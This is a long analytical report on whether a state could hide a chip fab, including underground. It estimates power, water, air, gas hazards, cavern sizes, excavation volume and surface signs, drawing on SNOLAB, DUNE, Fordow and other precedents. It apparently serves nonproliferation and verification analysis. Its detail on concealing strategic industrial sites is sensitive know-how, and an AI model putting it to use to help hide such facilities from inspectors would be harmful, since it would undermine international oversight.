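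According to Electrek, Elon Musk argues that wafers should stay contained at all times, which would make a traditional cleanroom unnecessary. *Musk Says Tesla Will Build A 2nm Dirty Fab* (Leong, 2026) reports his bet that Tesla will have a 2 nm fab in which he can eat a cheeseburger and smoke a cigar. In March 2026, Musk announced that his Terafab chip project would begin with an "advanced technology fab" in Austin (Fortune, 2026).

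This would make a fab much easier to hide, because a state could put it in an ordinary warehouse or a roughly finished tunnel. Critics dismissed the idea. The blogger damnang2 objects that advanced fabs run at ISO class 1 to 2, that a single breath releases millions of particles, and that cigar vapours would damage the mirrors in EUV scanners.

The part of that objection about particles is probably overstated. Class 1 or 2 describes the air around an exposed wafer better than the air in the hall, which many fabs with sealed carriers keep nearer class 5. Cleanroom Technology's *Why does Elon Musk think he can eat cheeseburgers* similarly notes that many fabs already use sealed carriers and that Musk's idea takes this approach further. A hall at class 6 or 7 may well be workable.

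The vapours are harder to dismiss because they seep through seals and filters that stop dust. Technicians also regularly open the tools to clean chambers and replace worn parts, which lets in whatever is in the room's air. A fab could put a clean tent around each open tool, but with 150 tools constantly needing attention, the tents would start to resemble a cleanroom.

A hidden fab also seems a poor place to try this first. Its yield would already be low, and it could not call in the tool makers when something went wrong. The savings would be modest too, because a dirtier hall needs fewer filters and fans but just as much power, water and exhaust treatment for the tools.

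### Power, water, gases and air

NIST expects each of the three fab buildings in Arizona to use 2.85 gigawatt-hours of electricity a day, an average of 119 megawatts. Area Development gives the first building's output as 20,000 wafers a month, so each wafer takes about 4.3 megawatt-hours. That is around twice TSMC's company-wide average, probably because the Arizona fab makes only advanced chips and uses EUV, which needs a lot of power. At the Arizona rate, a fab making 30,000 wafers a month would draw nearly 180 megawatts. Fortune (2024) gives a lower figure of about 100 megawatts for large chip plants in general. A large fab without EUV might draw between 100 and 180 megawatts, while 10 megawatts still looks reasonable for the small line.

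Roughly half of a fab's electricity runs the production tools and their pumps. The rest runs the equipment that keeps them supplied and cooled. Nearly all the electricity ends up as heat, which cooling water and air carry out of the building.

City water passes through filters, membranes and resins that remove almost all impurities. The resulting ultrapure water circulates constantly, because bacteria would grow in it if it stood still. Tools use it to rinse wafers after etching, polishing and cleaning. Area Development reports that TSMC used 35 billion gallons of ultrapure water in 2022, or about 9 cubic metres for each of the roughly 15 million wafers it shipped. Advanced wafers need more because they go through more cleaning steps.

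The first Arizona building will take 4.75 million gallons of city water a day, or 18,000 cubic metres, according to NIST. That is 27 cubic metres per wafer, even though High Country News reports that recycling is expected to meet 65 percent of the site's demand. Memory plants can use even more water. WRVO (2023), a public radio station, reports that Micron's planned complex in New York will need 48 million gallons a day.

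A small line would need 900 cubic metres of water a day at the Arizona rate, and probably 1,000 to 2,000 in practice, because many tools keep water flowing when idle. That is about what the homes in a small town use. The state could reduce this by recycling more. TSMC plans a treatment plant that will raise reuse in Arizona to at least 95 percent by 2028, with water lost only to evaporation.

Evaporation is hard to avoid, however. NIST assumes that the fab will discharge 80 percent of the water it takes in. If the remaining 20 percent evaporates in cooling towers, it carries away about 100 megawatts of heat, most of what the building produces. By the same calculation, a small line would have to evaporate about 360 cubic metres a day to shed 10 megawatts, however well it recycled the rest. It could instead use dry coolers, which work like a car radiator, but these take more space and electricity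 and work poorly in hot weather.

Used water leaves the tools through separate drains. The Arizona site will have systems for neutralising acids, removing fluoride and ammonia, treating the developer liquid from lithography, and recovering sulphuric acid. Each system needs its own tanks and pipes, even at a site that produces little of each waste.

Nitrogen is the main bulk gas. It purges pumps, carriers and tool chambers, and keeps air away from gases that would burn on contact. Large fabs can use tens of thousands of cubic metres an hour, so they usually make it on site by chilling air until it separates. Two suppliers are building such plants for TSMC in Arizona. A small line might need 1,000 to 2,000 cubic metres an hour. Buying that as liquid nitrogen would mean about two tanker deliveries a day, so a state that wanted little traffic at the site would probably install an air-separation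 unit there. Fabs also use smaller amounts of argon, oxygen, hydrogen, helium and dozens of speciality gases, some of them poisonous.

Ceiling fans push most of the cleanroom's air through filters, down past the tools and back up again. In a 5,000 m² hall, they might move 1.8 million cubic metres an hour, enough to filter all the air about 80 times an hour. The tools also draw off some air with their fumes, and the fab has to replace it with fresh make-up air. At around 1,500 cubic metres an hour for each tool, a small line would need more than 200,000 cubic metres of make-up air an hour. The fab has to filter all of it and bring it to the right temperature and humidity. Temperature matters because silicon expands when it warms. A rise of only 0.1 °C makes a 300 mm wafer about 78 nanometres wider, and the scanner has to correct for this.

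The exhaust leaves through separate ducts for acids, for ammonia and similar gases, for solvents and for hot air, because mixing them could clog the ducts with salt or start a fire. Small burners and scrubbers next to the tools destroy the most dangerous gases first, and larger scrubbers on the roof wash what remains. TSMC plans to destroy at least 90 percent of its fluorinated greenhouse gases in Arizona. EPA's *Micron New York Semiconductor Manufacturing*, a permitting page from the American environmental regulator, shows the kind of equipment around a conventional fab: boilers, cooling towers, emergency generators, storage tanks and a wastewater plant.

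| | Small line | Large fab |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Electricity, and therefore waste heat | about 10 MW | 100–180 MW |
| Fresh water per day | 1,000–2,000 m³ | about 27,000 m³ |
| Nitrogen per hour | 1,000–2,000 m³ | 20,000–50,000 m³ |
| Make-up air per hour | about 200,000 m³ | about 2 million m³ |

The water and electricity figures are based on the Arizona plans and TSMC's past consumption. The nitrogen and air figures are rough engineering estimates and could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

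### What a power dip does

The electricity supply has to be steady as well as large. SEMI F47, a common industry standard, requires tools to keep running if the voltage halves for a fifth of a second. A deeper or longer dip can put out the plasma in an etcher halfway through a layer, or stop a pump so that dirt flows back into a vacuum chamber. It can also leave wafers in a chemical bath too long. In a furnace, a batch of a hundred or more wafers, a tenth of a small line's monthly production, may cool at the wrong moment.

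Wafers waiting in sealed carriers usually survive a power cut, but the fab cannot restart immediately. If the exhaust fans have stopped, safety systems shut off the gases. Temperatures then drift, and staff have to clean and test the tools before processing good wafers again. In June 2019, a 13-minute power cut hit the memory fabs that Toshiba's former chip division shared with Western Digital in Yokkaichi, Japan. The plants took weeks to recover fully, and Western Digital expected to lose about 6 exabytes of memory.

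A hidden fab would need batteries or flywheels to bridge the first seconds of a power cut and generators after that. This is normal practice. In Arizona, the electricity company will install diesel generators to back up TSMC's second building. Equipment for 10 megawatts is easy to buy, but running on diesel for long would require a steady stream of fuel trucks. An isolated site with its own power station would avoid disturbances on the public grid, but any fault in the station could stop the fab.

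### Getting the machines in

The largest machine in chipmaking is ASML's High-NA EUV scanner, which prints finer lines than earlier EUV scanners and weighs more than 150 tonnes. Intel received its first one in more than 250 crates, packed into 43 freight containers. Several cargo planes flew them to Seattle, and 20 trucks took them on to Oregon. AnandTech's *ASML's First High-NA EUV Litho Scanner Arrives At Intel* reports that the assembled machine is three storeys tall and that Intel had to build a taller extension to its fab to fit it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel shares biggest unboxing video ever*, 250 engineers would need about six months to install the scanner, and would then have to calibrate it.

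No hidden fab is likely to have a high-NA EUV scanner. ASML had completed only six by July 2025 (van Gerven, 2025, *ASML ships first high-NA EUV production scanner*), and their owners are well known. Standard EUV scanners weigh up to about 180 tonnes each and are nearly as awkward to move.

Immersion DUV scanners are much easier to move and install. The main unit is roughly the size of a shipping container, with the laser in a separate cabinet. The system probably weighs 10 to 20 tonnes and would travel in tens of crates on a handful of trucks. It needs air-cushioned, temperature-controlled transport, a door or hatch about three metres wide and high, and a strong floor along the whole route to its final position. A practised team could probably install and calibrate one in two or three months, though a team without ASML's help might take far longer.

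The scanners are only a small part of the delivery. NIST estimates that each Arizona building will hold about 1,000 tools and that the equipment for one tool fills three trucks on average. At that rate, 150 tools would arrive in about 450 truckloads, or two or three a day over six months. That is ordinary traffic for a factory being fitted out, but it would stand out on a mountain road.

### Keeping it supplied

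Once an Arizona building is running, NIST expects 17 deliveries of supplies a day, on top of trucks bringing new equipment. Scaling this down to 1,000 wafers a month gives about six deliveries a week. The number might be closer to ten, because the small line would need nearly as many different chemicals as a large fab, in smaller amounts, and many of them cannot share a truck. Resist also has to stay cold. A large fab would receive about 180 deliveries a week. Trucks also have to take away waste acids and solvents, unless the site treats them itself.

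People add more traffic than goods do. About 2,300 people will travel to the first Arizona building every day, some 800 of whom work for vendors, including the companies that supply and service the tools. If staffing is proportional to the number of tools, a small line would need about 350 people, 120 of them in jobs that vendors normally fill. A secret fab could reduce the traffic by housing its workers on site, but it would have to recruit and train those 120 specialists itself or bring in outsiders, who would then know about the fab.

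Spare parts are harder to plan for than chemicals. Pump bearings, chamber linings and the quartz parts of furnaces wear out at fairly predictable rates, so a state could stockpile them. But if a lens, laser module or control board fails, the replacement may have to come from the original maker, and a line with only two scanners loses half its lithography capacity until it arrives.

| Constraint | Threshold | What the small line needs |
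| --- | --- | --- |
| Stillness | VC-D to VC-E (6.25 to 3.12 µm/s) under scanners and electron-beam tools | A stiff slab, with pedestals or platforms for a few dozen tools |
| Clean air | ISO class 1–2 around exposed wafers, about class 5 in the hall, harmful vapours at or below a few parts per billion | Sealed, purged carriers, plus particle and chemical filters |
| Utilities | No deep voltage dip longer than about 0.2 seconds; continuous water, gas and exhaust | 10 MW, 1,000–2,000 m³ of water a day and 200,000 m³ of fresh air an hour |
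| Transport | Openings about 3 m wide and high for DUV; a three-storey space for High-NA EUV | 450 truckloads of tools, then 6–10 deliveries a week and about 350 staff |

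## Running a fab underground

No advanced fab is publicly known to have operated inside rock, so the evidence on whether one could comes from laboratories, power stations and one unusual factory. If a state already had a cavern, the rock would give the fab a firm floor and shelter from wind and bombs, but would also make heat harder to remove and gas leaks more dangerous.

### What burial helps with

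Several precision laboratories have been built underground to reduce vibration. NIST, the American standards institute, buried two of the five wings of its Advanced Measurement Laboratory in Maryland 12 metres deep. Soueid, Amick and Zsirai (2005), in *Addressing the environmental challenges of the NIST Advanced Measurement Laboratory*, report floor vibration velocities of about 1 µm/s in some rooms, a third of VC-E, the limit for the most sensitive tools. Semiconductor Digest's *The ‘quietest’ lab* explains that the buried wings have no building on top, only two or three feet of soil, so wind cannot shake them.

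IBM and the Swiss university ETH Zurich share a nanotechnology centre in Rüschlikon, where the quietest laboratories are eight metres below ground, according to the research magazine Horizons. IBM gives their vibration as less than 0.1 µm/s at 1 Hz, about a thirtieth of the VC-E limit. Chemistry World's *New labs, shielded against all sources of background noise, host experiments* reports that the site is next to a motorway and above a railway tunnel. Digging down brought the rooms closer to the trains, so the low vibration probably comes mostly from isolation equipment and careful design.

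A fab that wanted only a quiet floor could therefore sit in a covered pit. The reasons for going deeper are concealment and protection.

Brunson Instrument, which makes optical measuring equipment, has run a factory inside a limestone bluff in Kansas City since 1960. In *Sixty Years in a Cave!*, on the company's blog, Buck (2020) writes that the untreated air stays at about 60°F (16°C) and that heating and cooling use a fraction of the energy a surface building needs. According to Brunson's *Our History is Solving Problems… the Old-Fashioned Way*, the factory covers over 220,000 square feet (20,000 m²), and the rock makes it easier to hold tolerances of a few millionths of an inch. Those tolerances are coarser than a scanner's, but the factory shows that precision manufacturing can run in a cave for decades.

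The energy saving would not carry over to a fab, because a small line releases about 10 MW of heat and rock conducts heat slowly. SNOLAB, a physics laboratory two kilometres down in a working Canadian nickel mine, receives only 100 kW of heat from the surrounding 42°C rock, according to *Infrastructure Development for underground labs* (Smith, 2013). Cool rock around a fab of similar size might absorb about the same amount, or 1 percent of the heat from the small line.

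A working mine would have other drawbacks as a site. Mining sets off small earthquakes at unpredictable times, and SNOLAB's experiments have to withstand floor velocities of up to 800 millimetres per second, a quarter of a million times the VC-E limit. Blasting has also shifted the laboratory's air pressure by up to 3 percent.

Depth helps protect a fab against bombs, though this matters only once someone has found it. Iran put its Fordow uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain, and the United States hit it with 12 of its heaviest bunker-busting bombs in June 2025. NTI's *Fordow Fuel Enrichment Plant (FFEP)* describes the extent of the damage as unclear. A fab would be easier than Fordow to disable without breaching the cavern, because a shock could knock its scanners out of alignment for months, and destroying its power supply or air shafts would stop production.

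### Fitting the layout into a cavern

Intel's *How a Semiconductor Factory Works* describes a typical large fab as a 70-foot (21-metre) building with four levels. Fans fill the top level, above the cleanroom. The subfab, under the cleanroom, contains pumps and transformers, and the bottom level holds chillers, electrical panels and the main pipes.

Many caverns are tall enough for this stack, but few are as wide as a fab. *Excavation of a 69-m diameter and 94-m high cavern* (2026), by Asaoka, Tanaka and colleagues, describes the cavern for Japan's Hyper-Kamiokande neutrino detector. The paper explains that a cavern's stability depends mainly on its span, the shortest distance across the roof. Length matters much less, so engineers who need more room usually dig a longer hall. Hyper-Kamiokande's 69-metre span is the widest in the paper's comparison, which leaves out mines and military sites.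 The next widest, at 61 metres, is an ice hockey hall in Gjøvik, Norway, that opened in 1993.

A square cleanroom for the small line would be 71 metres across, just beyond the record. NIST's *Draft Environmental Assessment for Micron ID1, Boise, Idaho* puts the cleanroom of a large planned memory fab at about 600,000 square feet. A square cleanroom of that size would be 236 metres across.

But a cleanroom can be long and narrow. The table uses the dimensions that Asaoka and colleagues list and assumes that the cleanroom covers the whole floor of each hall, with the other levels above and below it.

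| Hall | Span × length × height (m) | Floor (m²) | Halls for the small line | Halls for the large fab |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gjøvik ice hall, Norway | 61 × 91 × 25 | 5,600 | 1 | 11 |
| Baihetan power station, China | 34 × 438 × 89 | 14,900 | a third of one | 4 |
| Kazunogawa power station, Japan | 34 × 210 × 54 | 7,100 | 1 | 8–9 |
| DUNE detector hall, United States | 20 × 145 × 28 | 2,900 | 2 | 21 |
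| CJPL laboratory hall, China | 14 × 130 × 14 | 1,800 | 3 | 33 |

The small line would fit into the Gjøvik hall or 150 metres of an ordinary power-station cavern. It could also use two or three narrower halls joined by tunnels, although the CJPL halls are too low for the full stack of levels.

Long halls would slow a large fab down only slightly. In a hall as wide as Gjøvik's, its cleanroom would be nearly a kilometre long. If that added 500 metres to each of a wafer's thousand moves, and carriers travelled at walking pace, a three-month process would take about four days longer. The extra pipes, ducts and cables would be a bigger problem.

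The levels around the cleanroom take up most of the space. Exyte's *300 mm wafer fab in Shanghai* describes a plant for 28 to 14 nm chips with 34,000 m² of cleanroom in a building of 130,000 m². At that ratio, the small line would need about 19,000 m² across all its levels, close to the size of Brunson's cave. Some of this is office and storage space that could stay outside.

The support equipment could also go in a separate hall. SNOLAB's designers first planned one big cavity, then switched to several smaller ones with the utilities in separate tunnels. A fab laid out like this would have solid rock between its pumps and its scanners. Its cleanroom could stand on a slab poured directly onto the rock, whereas the Belgian research centre imec had to put one of its cleanrooms on 831 piles, each 60 feet deep, according to R&D World. However, the vacuum and exhaust pipes would be longer and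 would have to be wider to work as well as shorter ones.

### Where the heat could go

The water flow needed to carry heat away is

Q = P / (ρ × c × ΔT)

where P is the heat output, ρ is the density of water, c is its heat capacity and ΔT is how much it warms up. For 10 MW and a rise of 10°C, this gives 10,000,000 / (1,000 × 4,186 × 10) = 0.24 m³ a second, or about 20,000 m³ a day. A pipe half a metre wide could carry that. A large fab, at 100 to 180 MW, would need 2.4 to 4.3 m³ a second.

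Underground laboratories have much less heat to remove than a fab. SNOLAB has 1 MW of cooling. DUNE, an American neutrino experiment under construction nearly 1.5 km down in a former gold mine, allows 360 kW for each of its four detectors, according to *Deep Underground Neutrino Experiment (DUNE), Far Detector Technical Design Report, Volume III* (2020). *Long-Baseline Neutrino Facility (LBNF) and Deep Underground Neutrino Experiment (DUNE) Conceptual Design* (2016) puts four compressors that draw 2.6 MW on the surface, because power and cooling cost much less there.

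That design removes the heat released underground with a spray chamber, where warm water from the chillers falls through the mine's outgoing air, which carries the heat up an exhaust shaft. Removing 2.1 MW this way takes between 66 and 137 m³ of air a second, depending on how warm the air is when it arrives. At the same ratio, removing 10 MW would take roughly 300 to 650 m³ a second. With air moving at a fast 15 metres per second, the exhaust shaft would have to be 5 to 7 metres across, and it would release warm, damp air at the surface.

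A river is a much better option. The small line would warm a river flowing at 20 m³ a second by 0.12°C, which would be hard to pick out from natural variation. A large fab drawing 180 MW would warm the same river by more than 2°C, so it would need a far bigger river to hide its heat.

An underground hydropower station might be the best host. It already has large caverns, access tunnels, its own electricity and a strong flow of water. If 100 m³ of water passed through its turbines each second, the small line's heat would warm that water by 0.02°C. The turbines would shake the rock at a few cycles per second, which is too slow for gaps in the structure to block much of the vibration. The fab would therefore have to be some distance away, or its scanners would have to sit on platforms that actively cancel vibration.

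Some underground plants draw their cooling water from wells or reservoirs. *UFC 3-410-03FA*, a US military design manual, allows for both and warns that the water's chemistry affects how quickly the condensers foul. Even if a closed reservoir filled the whole Hyper-Kamiokande cavern, about 320,000 m³, the small line would warm it by 10°C in 16 days. The fab might be able to rely on such a reservoir during an inspection of the river outlet, but not for a year of production.

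### How large the air shafts would be

Even with water cooling, the small line needs 200,000 m³ of make-up air an hour, or 56 m³ a second. At an air speed of 10 metres per second, the intake and exhaust each need a shaft 2.7 metres across. The large fab would need ten times as much air, so its intake and exhaust would each need a shaft more than 8 metres across or several smaller ones.

The small line's shafts would be modest by mining standards, but they would carry an unusually large amount of fresh air for a clean underground space. SNOLAB receives 47 m³ of mine air every second, but only a tenth enters the laboratory, and most of the rest cools the chillers. The small line would need 12 times as much fresh air as SNOLAB for a cleanroom of about the same size.

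A state could cut this by cooling, filtering and recirculating the air that has only picked up heat from the tools. The chemical exhausts would still have to leave. Long ducts give vapours more time to condense and corrode the duct walls, so it would make sense to put the scrubbers underground, close to the tools.

### Silane, arsine and hydrogen in a confined space

Silane, which fabs use to deposit silicon and silicon-based insulators, usually catches fire as soon as it touches air. Sometimes a fast leak mixes with the air first and then explodes. Outdoors or in a building with weak wall panels, much of the blast can escape. In a cavern, the rock would confine the pressure and the tunnels would channel it towards other halls and the exits.

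Arsine, a source of arsenic for implantation, destroys red blood cells. The American workplace limit is 0.05 parts per million, and 3 parts per million is immediately dangerous. The small line's cleanroom holds about 22,500 m³ of air, so about 220 grams of arsine, evenly mixed, would bring the whole room to 3 parts per million. Arsine is heavier than air and could collect in the subfab or a downward-sloping tunnel. Many fabs now reduce the risk by storing the gas in cylinders filled with a porous solid that holds it below atmospheric pressure, so a leak mostly draws air in.

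Hydrogen rises and can gather under a curved cavern roof, and it burns in air at concentrations of about 4 to 75 percent. Fabs without EUV need less of it, since EUV scanners use hydrogen to keep their mirrors clean.

Even nitrogen, which is harmless in normal air, could kill people if the ventilation failed. If the fans stopped while 1,500 m³ of nitrogen an hour kept flowing into the cleanroom, oxygen would fall from 20.9 percent to the usual safety limit of 19.5 percent in about an hour, and sooner near where the gas entered. Automatic valves would normally shut off the supply, but the tools would then lose their purge gas and the fab would probably lose wafers.

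The conceptual design for DUNE deals with a related danger, since each detector holds about 17,000 tonnes of liquid argon, which can suffocate people but does not burn or poison them. The design includes gas sensors, walls between the caverns and neighbouring tunnels that resist fire for four hours, and an emergency generator with 48 hours of fuel. It allows at most 144 people on the level and requires everyone to leave if the ventilation fails unexpectedly. The small line has about 350 staff, but they would work in shifts, so the number underground at once might be similar to DUNE's limit.

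Surface fabs keep dangerous gases in ventilated cabinets and pipe the most dangerous ones through double-walled tubes. An underground fab could add a second staff exit and a separate gas store with its own exhaust shaft. These measures seem feasible for the small line, which would hold fairly small stocks of gas. A state might accept more risk to its workers than a company would, but a serious fire could destroy machines the state could not replace, and the smoke would come out on the surface.

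### Keeping out dust, water and radon

SNOLAB is the closest precedent for an underground cleanroom, and Smith gives its clean area as 4,940 m², almost exactly that of the small line. The laboratory keeps its air at class 2000 on an older American scale, which allows up to 2,000 particles of 0.5 µm or larger per cubic foot. That is about 70,000 per cubic metre, which is 20 times the limit for ISO class 5 and falls between classes 6 and 7. This may be clean enough if wafers are kept in sealed carriers. A fab could also build cleaner rooms inside the main one, as some experiments at SNOLAB do.

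The first defence against dust is to seal the rock. CERN Courier's *The deepest clean lab in the world* (2018) describes a 10-centimetre layer of sprayed concrete throughout the laboratory, topped with a smoother layer that workers applied by hand. Paint covers the concrete, and fans keep the cleaner areas at a higher pressure so that air leaks outwards.

Fresh concrete gives off ammonia, so a fab in a newly lined cavern would need a good sealant, strong chemical filters or a long wait before production. An inner building with its own walls and roof would also help, and would catch drips.

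Goods enter SNOLAB through an area the staff call the car wash. *Radioactivity Control at SNOLAB* (Jillings, 2015) describes how workers wash each delivery in a dirty-side room, move it through a second set of doors and wash it again in a clean-side room. They clean delicate equipment and wrap it in three bags before it comes down. They remove one bag in each washing room and leave the last on until installation. The same routine would work for a fab's tools, most of which already arrive in sealed wrapping.

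A clean underground site takes more staff time to run. According to Lab Manager's *SNOLAB doing science in an active mine*, staff need about an hour to get from the surface to productive work, including a shower and a change of clothes, and about as long to get out. SNOLAB therefore runs ten-hour shifts to get eight hours of work. According to Symmetry's *Scientists celebrate completion of underground physics laboratory* (2012), most of the 45 to 60 people who went in each day were employees who kept the lab clean.

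Much of this effort comes from sharing a deep shaft with a mine. The lift cage at SNOLAB measures 3.7 by 1.5 by 2.6 metres, too narrow for the main unit of an immersion scanner, and larger loads have to hang in slings. A level road tunnel into a hillside would instead let trucks drive up to the washing room and staff reach the cleanroom in minutes.

Mine air can also corrode copper. Hydrogen sulphide left copper sulphide on the electronics of SNOLAB's original detector, and the laboratory has since added equipment to remove the gas. The copper wiring on a half-finished wafer is much finer and would corrode sooner. A state could avoid most of this corrosion by choosing rock without sulphide ores and drawing its air from the surface.

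Radon, a radioactive gas that seeps out of rock, is probably a smaller concern. Alpha particles from its decay products can flip bits in finished chips. SNOLAB measures about 120 to 130 becquerels per cubic metre, slightly above the level at which the World Health Organization suggests action in homes. A fab would keep the level low by replacing all the cleanroom air with surface air about nine times an hour, and purged carriers would protect the wafers. A packaging line might need more care, because radioactive contamination next to a finished chip stays there.

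How much water leaks in depends on the site. Asaoka and colleagues report little inflow at Hyper-Kamiokande, which is mostly in high-quality rock. DUNE will use a chain of pumps to lift water to the surface. If such pumps failed in a fab with the usual stack of levels, the water would reach the electrical panels first. A hillside tunnel that slopes gently outwards would drain without pumps, and the fab could purify and use some of the inflow. SNOLAB already takes its utility water from the mine, and the Canada Foundation for Innovation lists an ultrapure water plant and a liquid nitrogen plant among SNOLAB's underground equipment.

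### Why Fordow was easier to bury

Fordow is the obvious precedent for a secret high-technology plant in a mountain, but centrifuges need far less from their surroundings than chipmaking tools do. NTI describes two halls designed for about 3,000 centrifuges in total, all of one basic type. Each spins uranium hexafluoride gas to separate the lighter uranium from the heavier. The gas moves between centrifuges through sealed pipes at below room pressure, so small leaks draw air in. It is toxic and corrosive, but it is the only process gas, and the plant produces very little exhaust.

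| | Fordow's centrifuge halls | Small line |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main machines | about 3,000 of one type | about 150 of dozens of types |
| Electricity | probably less than 1 MW | about 10 MW |
| Fresh air | mainly for the staff | about 200,000 m³ an hour |
| Materials | a few tonnes of uranium a year | 6–10 deliveries a week |
| Effect of one broken machine | slightly lower output | possibly a complete stop |

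The figures for Fordow's electricity, air and materials are rough estimates based on the type of centrifuge.

A centrifuge plant can also achieve its purpose with very little output. NTI cites a calculation that 3,000 of Fordow's centrifuges would take 90 years to enrich one year's fuel for a standard power reactor. But a bomb needs only tens of kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which fits in a small vehicle. A fab, by contrast, has to deliver thousands of chips every month, and those chips then need a hidden data centre.

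Even so, the United States, France and Britain exposed Fordow in September 2009, more than two years before the plant began enriching uranium to 20 percent.

### Whether either fab could work

The small line looks feasible in rock. SNOLAB has kept a cleanroom of the same size clean at far greater depth, caverns of the right size are common, and a river or hydropower station could carry away the heat. Gas safety and chemical contamination are the least tested parts, because no underground laboratory handles anything like a fab's mix of chemicals. A state could learn a lot by first running a few deposition and etching tools in a tunnel. Moving a 7 nm process underground would probably be easier than learning to run one without foreign help.

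The large fab is also physically possible, but it would be one of the biggest underground works ever built. It would need at least four halls the size of Baihetan's, a large river for cooling and fresh-air shafts with ten times the capacity. A state that wanted more chips would do better to bury a second or third small line at another site. It would have to buy another set of tools for each line, but every site could use an ordinary cavern and a modest river. If one site were found, the others could keep running.

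## Digging the space: volume, time and visible traces

Both example fabs could fit in rock caverns, but a state without suitable caverns would have to dig its own. The volume of rock removed largely determines how long the work takes and how much of it outsiders can see.

### How much rock has to come out

The small line's 5,000 m² cleanroom needs a hall of 105,000 m³ if the hall is 21 metres high, the height of Intel's typical fab with all its levels. The table adds utility caverns 10 metres high for chillers, generators, gas stores and water treatment, with 3,000 m² of floor for the small line and 30,000 m² for the large fab. It assumes 1 km of tunnel for the small line and 5 km for the large fab, each with a cross-section of 50 m². It then adds a tenth for air shafts and overbreak, the extra rock that blasting brings down. Broken rock takes up about 1.5 times as much space as solid rock,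 a ratio engineers call the swell factor.

| | Small line | Large fab |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main halls | 105,000 m³ | 1,260,000 m³ |
| Utility caverns | 30,000 m³ | 300,000 m³ |
| Tunnels | 50,000 m³ | 250,000 m³ |
| Shafts and overbreak | about 20,000 m³ | about 180,000 m³ |
| Total solid rock | about 200,000 m³ | about 2 million m³ |
| Loose spoil | 300,000 m³ | 3 million m³ |
| Weight, at 2.7 tonnes per m³ | 540,000 tonnes | 5.4 million tonnes |
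| Truckloads of 20 tonnes | 27,000 | 270,000 |
| Area of a heap averaging 10 m high | 3 hectares | 30 hectares |

The volumes of the tunnels and utility caverns are guesses, so either total could be a third too high or too low. The DUNE neutrino experiment is a rough check, because its two detector halls together have slightly more floor area than the small line's cleanroom. Fermilab, which leads the project, puts the excavation at close to 800,000 tons, or about 270,000 m³ of rock if those are US short tons. The two halls account for about 160,000 m³, and a utility cavern and connecting tunnels make up the rest. The whole excavation was therefore 1.7 times the volume of the halls, compared with an estimate of about twice for the small line.

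### How long the digging takes

DUNE's crews spent almost two years blasting and removing rock, at a rate of 11,000 to 12,000 m³ a month. They had to take their machines apart, lower them down an existing shaft and reassemble them at the bottom. University of Chicago's *DUNE completes underground excavation in South Dakota for massive neutrino experiment* puts the full excavation at three years. The 320,000 m³ Hyper-Kamiokande cavern took a little under three years, or about 10,000 m³ a month. Excavation should go at least that fast at a hillside site where trucks can drive up to the rock face.

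Digging the space for the small line would take 20 months at 10,000 m³ a month. Two crews, each advancing 100 metres a month, could finish the kilometre of tunnel in the first five months, and the caverns would take the other 15. Lining the rock and pouring the floors might add six months, even if some of that work overlapped with the digging. The first tools could then arrive a little over two years after the first blast. Bad rock or flooding could easily add a year.

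The large fab would take 17 years to dig at the same rate. Six crews working in separate parts of the mountain could cut that to about three years, plus time for access tunnels and lining. They would fill about 270 trucks a day, compared with 45 for the small line, and would probably need more tunnel entrances.

Money seems a smaller problem than time. If excavation and rock support cost $200 to $1,000 per cubic metre, a very rough range for civil projects in decent rock, the small line's caverns would cost $40 million to $200 million. Published budgets are hard to compare because they include much more than digging. Physics World's *Excavation of huge caverns complete for the US Deep Underground Neutrino Experiment*, for example, gives $1.5 billion for DUNE's whole host facility. China expects to spend about $400 million and seven years on an underground laboratory for nuclear waste disposal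 at Beishan, in the Gobi Desert.

### What earlier builders managed

The 816 plant at Fuling in China, a secret plutonium factory from the Third Front campaign to move industry inland, is the closest match to the large fab. Its caverns have more than 104,000 m² of floor, connected by over 20 km of tunnels, and the tallest is almost 80 metres high. Chinese accounts put the excavation at about 1.5 million m³ and the cost at more than 700 million yuan. Over 60,000 military engineers worked on it. China cancelled the nearly complete plant in 1984, after 17 years of construction. The digging probably took about half that time. Modern drilling machines need far fewer people, but the large fab would need a bigger excavation.

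The Soviet Union founded its underground plutonium complex at Zheleznogorsk, in Siberia, in 1950. The first of three reactors inside the mountain started in 1958, using cooling water from the Yenisei river. The closed town beside it still has about 80,000 people. There are few reliable figures for how much rock was excavated, though writers often compare the volume with that of the Moscow metro.

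Fordow, near the city of Qom, was much smaller. *The Fordow Enrichment Plant, aka Al Ghadir* (Albright, Pabian and Stricker, 2019) includes design drawings from an Iranian archive that Israel had seized. The main hall is 250 metres long and 13 metres wide. If it is 8 metres high, its volume is 26,000 m³, a quarter that of the small line's main hall. The tunnels have traps near the entrances to catch blast and debris from bombs, which might also be useful in a fab.

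Iran's newer tunnels at Pickaxe Mountain, just south of its Natanz enrichment site, are a reason to doubt optimistic schedules. Iran began digging in late 2020. Almost five years later, the complex was still unfinished, according to *Update on Iran’s Mountain Facilities South of the Natanz Enrichment Plant* by Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso. Water was flowing steadily from one entrance, perhaps because the builders had hit unexpected geology. *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (Bermudez, 2026) reports more construction in 2026 than in any earlier year. Nobody outside Iran seems to have a reliable figure for the volume, and threats of attack may have changed the plans.

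| Project | Size | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DUNE | about 270,000 m³ | almost 2 years of main excavation |
| 816 plant | about 1.5 million m³ | 17 years, never finished |
| Zheleznogorsk | three reactors; volume uncertain | 8 years to the first reactor |
| Fordow | main hall about 26,000 m³ | at least 3 years, possibly 7, before exposure in 2009 |
| Pickaxe Mountain | four tunnel entrances; volume unknown | 6 years so far |

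Secrecy did not obviously slow these builders, so the small line's two-year schedule is plausible for a state with experienced tunnelling companies. Judging by Pickaxe Mountain, though, three or four years would be a safer plan.

### What shows on the surface

Spoil is the hardest trace to avoid. A fresh heap usually differs in colour from the ground around it, and its volume gives a rough measure of the excavated space. Experts at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies used spoil heaps and other satellite data to estimate that the Pickaxe Mountain halls lie 80 to 100 metres deep, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iranian nuclear site being built deep underground poses a new challenge*. The experts also measured the four entrances, each about 6 metres wide and 8 metres high, which is roughly the cross-section of the tunnels in the table above.

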